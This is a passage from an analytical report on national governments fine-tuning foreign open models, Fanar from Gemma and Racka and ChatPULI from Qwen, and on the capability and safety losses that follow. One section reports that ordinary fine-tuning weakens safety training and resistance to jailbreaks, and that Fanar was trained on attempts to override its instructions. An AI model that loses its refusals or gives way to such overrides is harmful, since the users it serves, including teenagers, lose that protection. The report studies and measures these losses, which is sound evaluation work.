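| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 82.97 | 85.37 |
| General knowledge in English (MMLU) | 78.89 | 77.38 |

Gemma solved 12 of the 30 problems on AIME24 and Fanar solved 7, a gap that could be luck. Gemma's lead on MATH500, 443 correct answers to 405, is much less likely to be luck. Gemma leads on all four mathematics tests, and even on the Fanar team's own test of Arabic conversation.

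The main cause of the lost capability is probably that the Fanar team did not repeat Google's reinforcement learning, which had rewarded correct mathematics. The team relied instead on worked examples and preference training. With 256 chips, it could hardly be expected to reproduce Google's post-training.

Forgetting may also have contributed. The earlier comparison of the two pretrained models showed no loss in English, but the tests that Abbas and colleagues name for that comparison used fixed answer options, a format that Joshi and colleagues found comparatively stable. For the same reason, Fanar's lead on MMLU doesn't settle the question. Testing both pretrained checkpoints on mathematics would help to answer it.

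These gaps can't be attributed to value training alone, because the two chatbots differ in everything done to them after the shared checkpoint. To isolate the effect of value training, the Fanar team would need to train a second Fanar on the same data without the cultural examples. If that model were just as weak at mathematics, Qatar could keep its cultural training and work on better reasoning examples.

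Starting from an instruct checkpoint keeps the skills the model gained in its original post-training, but makes losing them during further training more of a risk. Egypt's Karnak, which began from a finished Qwen chatbot, scored 20.0% on AIME24 in the Qatari tests, compared with 76.7% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is closely related to Karnak's base but isn't the same model, and the two may have been tested with different reasoning settings. Still, the gap is large enough to justify testing Karnak against the exact checkpoint it came from.

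### What happens to safety training

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this in a 2024 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Results from Joshi and colleagues suggest that the learning rate matters a great deal. When their training was too aggressive, models became less likely to refuse harmful requests, less resistant to jailbreaks, and worse at code and mathematics.

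Racka appears to have lost much of the safe behaviour of the Qwen chatbot it came from. With reasoning switched on, it scored 9.0 for avoiding toxic language, compared with Qwen's 90.2. Its score for avoiding bias fell from 90.2 to 24.5. Osváth and colleagues explain that Qwen learned safe behaviour in post-training and that Racka's makers didn't reinforce it.

That explanation is incomplete, because Qwen's pretrained checkpoint scored 90.4 on the toxicity test before chat training. Off-topic replies also score high on the test, so a high score doesn't necessarily reflect safety training. Racka scored 60.6 with reasoning switched off, which suggests continued pretraining had damaged its reasoning mode in particular.

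Fanar's safety results are mixed. It scored 86.51 for safety and alignment, compared with 92.75 for Google's chatbot. The gap doesn't come from losing Google's safety training, because Fanar was built from the pretrained checkpoint, which never had that training. Fanar did better at resisting jailbreaks (59.72 against 47.99), probably because its team had created training examples of users trying to override the model's instructions.

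Abbas and colleagues conclude that their training made Fanar safer than Gemma overall, by 72.62 to 70.53. The overall score is a plain average of nine categories, and Fanar's lead comes from its scores on jailbreaks and on fairness and bias. Gemma is slightly ahead across the other seven. Fanar's six-point deficit in safety and alignment could matter more than the average for a public chatbot that teenagers use.

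### Paying again for each new base

When Google releases a better Gemma, a government that adapted the old one can't simply add its changes to the new weights, because the new model may have different layers and will have learned different internal patterns. The government has to run the training again, but it can reuse its text, example answers and tests. The Fanar team, for example, reused the best of its earlier data when it moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

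An adapted model can quickly fall behind newer base models in general capability. The earlier Fanar, with 9 billion weights, scored 58.3% on an Arabic translation of a general knowledge test. Fanar-27B scored 67.4%, but Google's unadapted Gemma 3 chatbot scored 67.65%. Switching to the new Gemma would therefore have brought the whole improvement on this test, though part of it comes from the larger size. On the Qatari team's cultural test, the old Fanar still beat the new Gemma, by 3.86 to 3.34.

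Hungary has had a similar experience. Its adapted model, ChatPULI, scored 50.0% on a translated knowledge test, while Qwen3 4B, which has half as many weights and was not specially adapted to Hungarian, scored 71.5%. But ChatPULI correctly answered 17.4% of short factual questions about Hungary, against 8.4% for Qwen3 4B. New foreign models quickly catch up with adapted models in general ability, while adapted models seem to keep their advantage in local knowledge and values for longer. It is therefore risky for a government to justify an adaptation by its general test scores.

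The computing is affordable. Osváth and colleagues estimate that, at a Hungarian supercomputer's list price of €1.115 per chip-hour, continued pretraining cost about €4,300 for ChatPULI, €9,900 for PULI Trio-Q and €20,500 for Racka. Fanar's 75,000 chip-hours would cost about €84,000 at the same rate, though its newer chips would probably cost more per hour. These figures exclude failed experiments, post-training and salaries.

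Checking values takes more human work. A new base model differs in the views it expresses and the questions it refuses, so native speakers have to repeat the tests on family life, religion and borders, and correct whatever has changed. Qatar again has to decide whether to switch, since Google has released Gemma 4. A ministry can instead keep its old model, which may be good enough for answering questions from official documents.

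### Deciding when to stop

The Fanar team reports computing a composite benchmark score every 1,000 training batches during post-training. When long-context training made short answers worse, the team added another training stage to restore the balance instead of going back to an earlier checkpoint.

In a composite score, a gain in conversation can hide a loss in mathematics. *Replay on Demand* (2026) avoids this by measuring the loss in four groups of abilities separately.

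ChatPULI's developers added a final stage of training on Hungarian text because they had noticed an "increased number of grammatical errors", but they reported no error rate before or after it. According to Osváth and colleagues, none of the three Hungarian teams they reviewed had measured forgetting.

Joshi and colleagues propose two rules for choosing between training runs. One adds the gain in the new ability to the change in the old ones and picks the highest total:

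$$U = \Delta_{\text{new}} + \Delta_{\text{old}}$$

A ministry can set a maximum acceptable loss in capability and pick the largest cultural gain within that limit. This suits a ministry better than weighing gains directly against losses, because a point on a cultural test and a point in mathematics have no common unit. Officials could decide, for example, to accept a loss of two points in mathematics but none in refusing harmful requests.

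Applying such a rule doesn't have to take many tests or training runs. Joshi and colleagues made the same choices using three tests, of general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, as they did using their full set of nine. By starting with small batches and searching for a suitable learning rate, they needed four training runs instead of 21, although this found a slightly worse setting for law. A ministry changing a model's values would also need to test how well the model argues for the view that its training discouraged.
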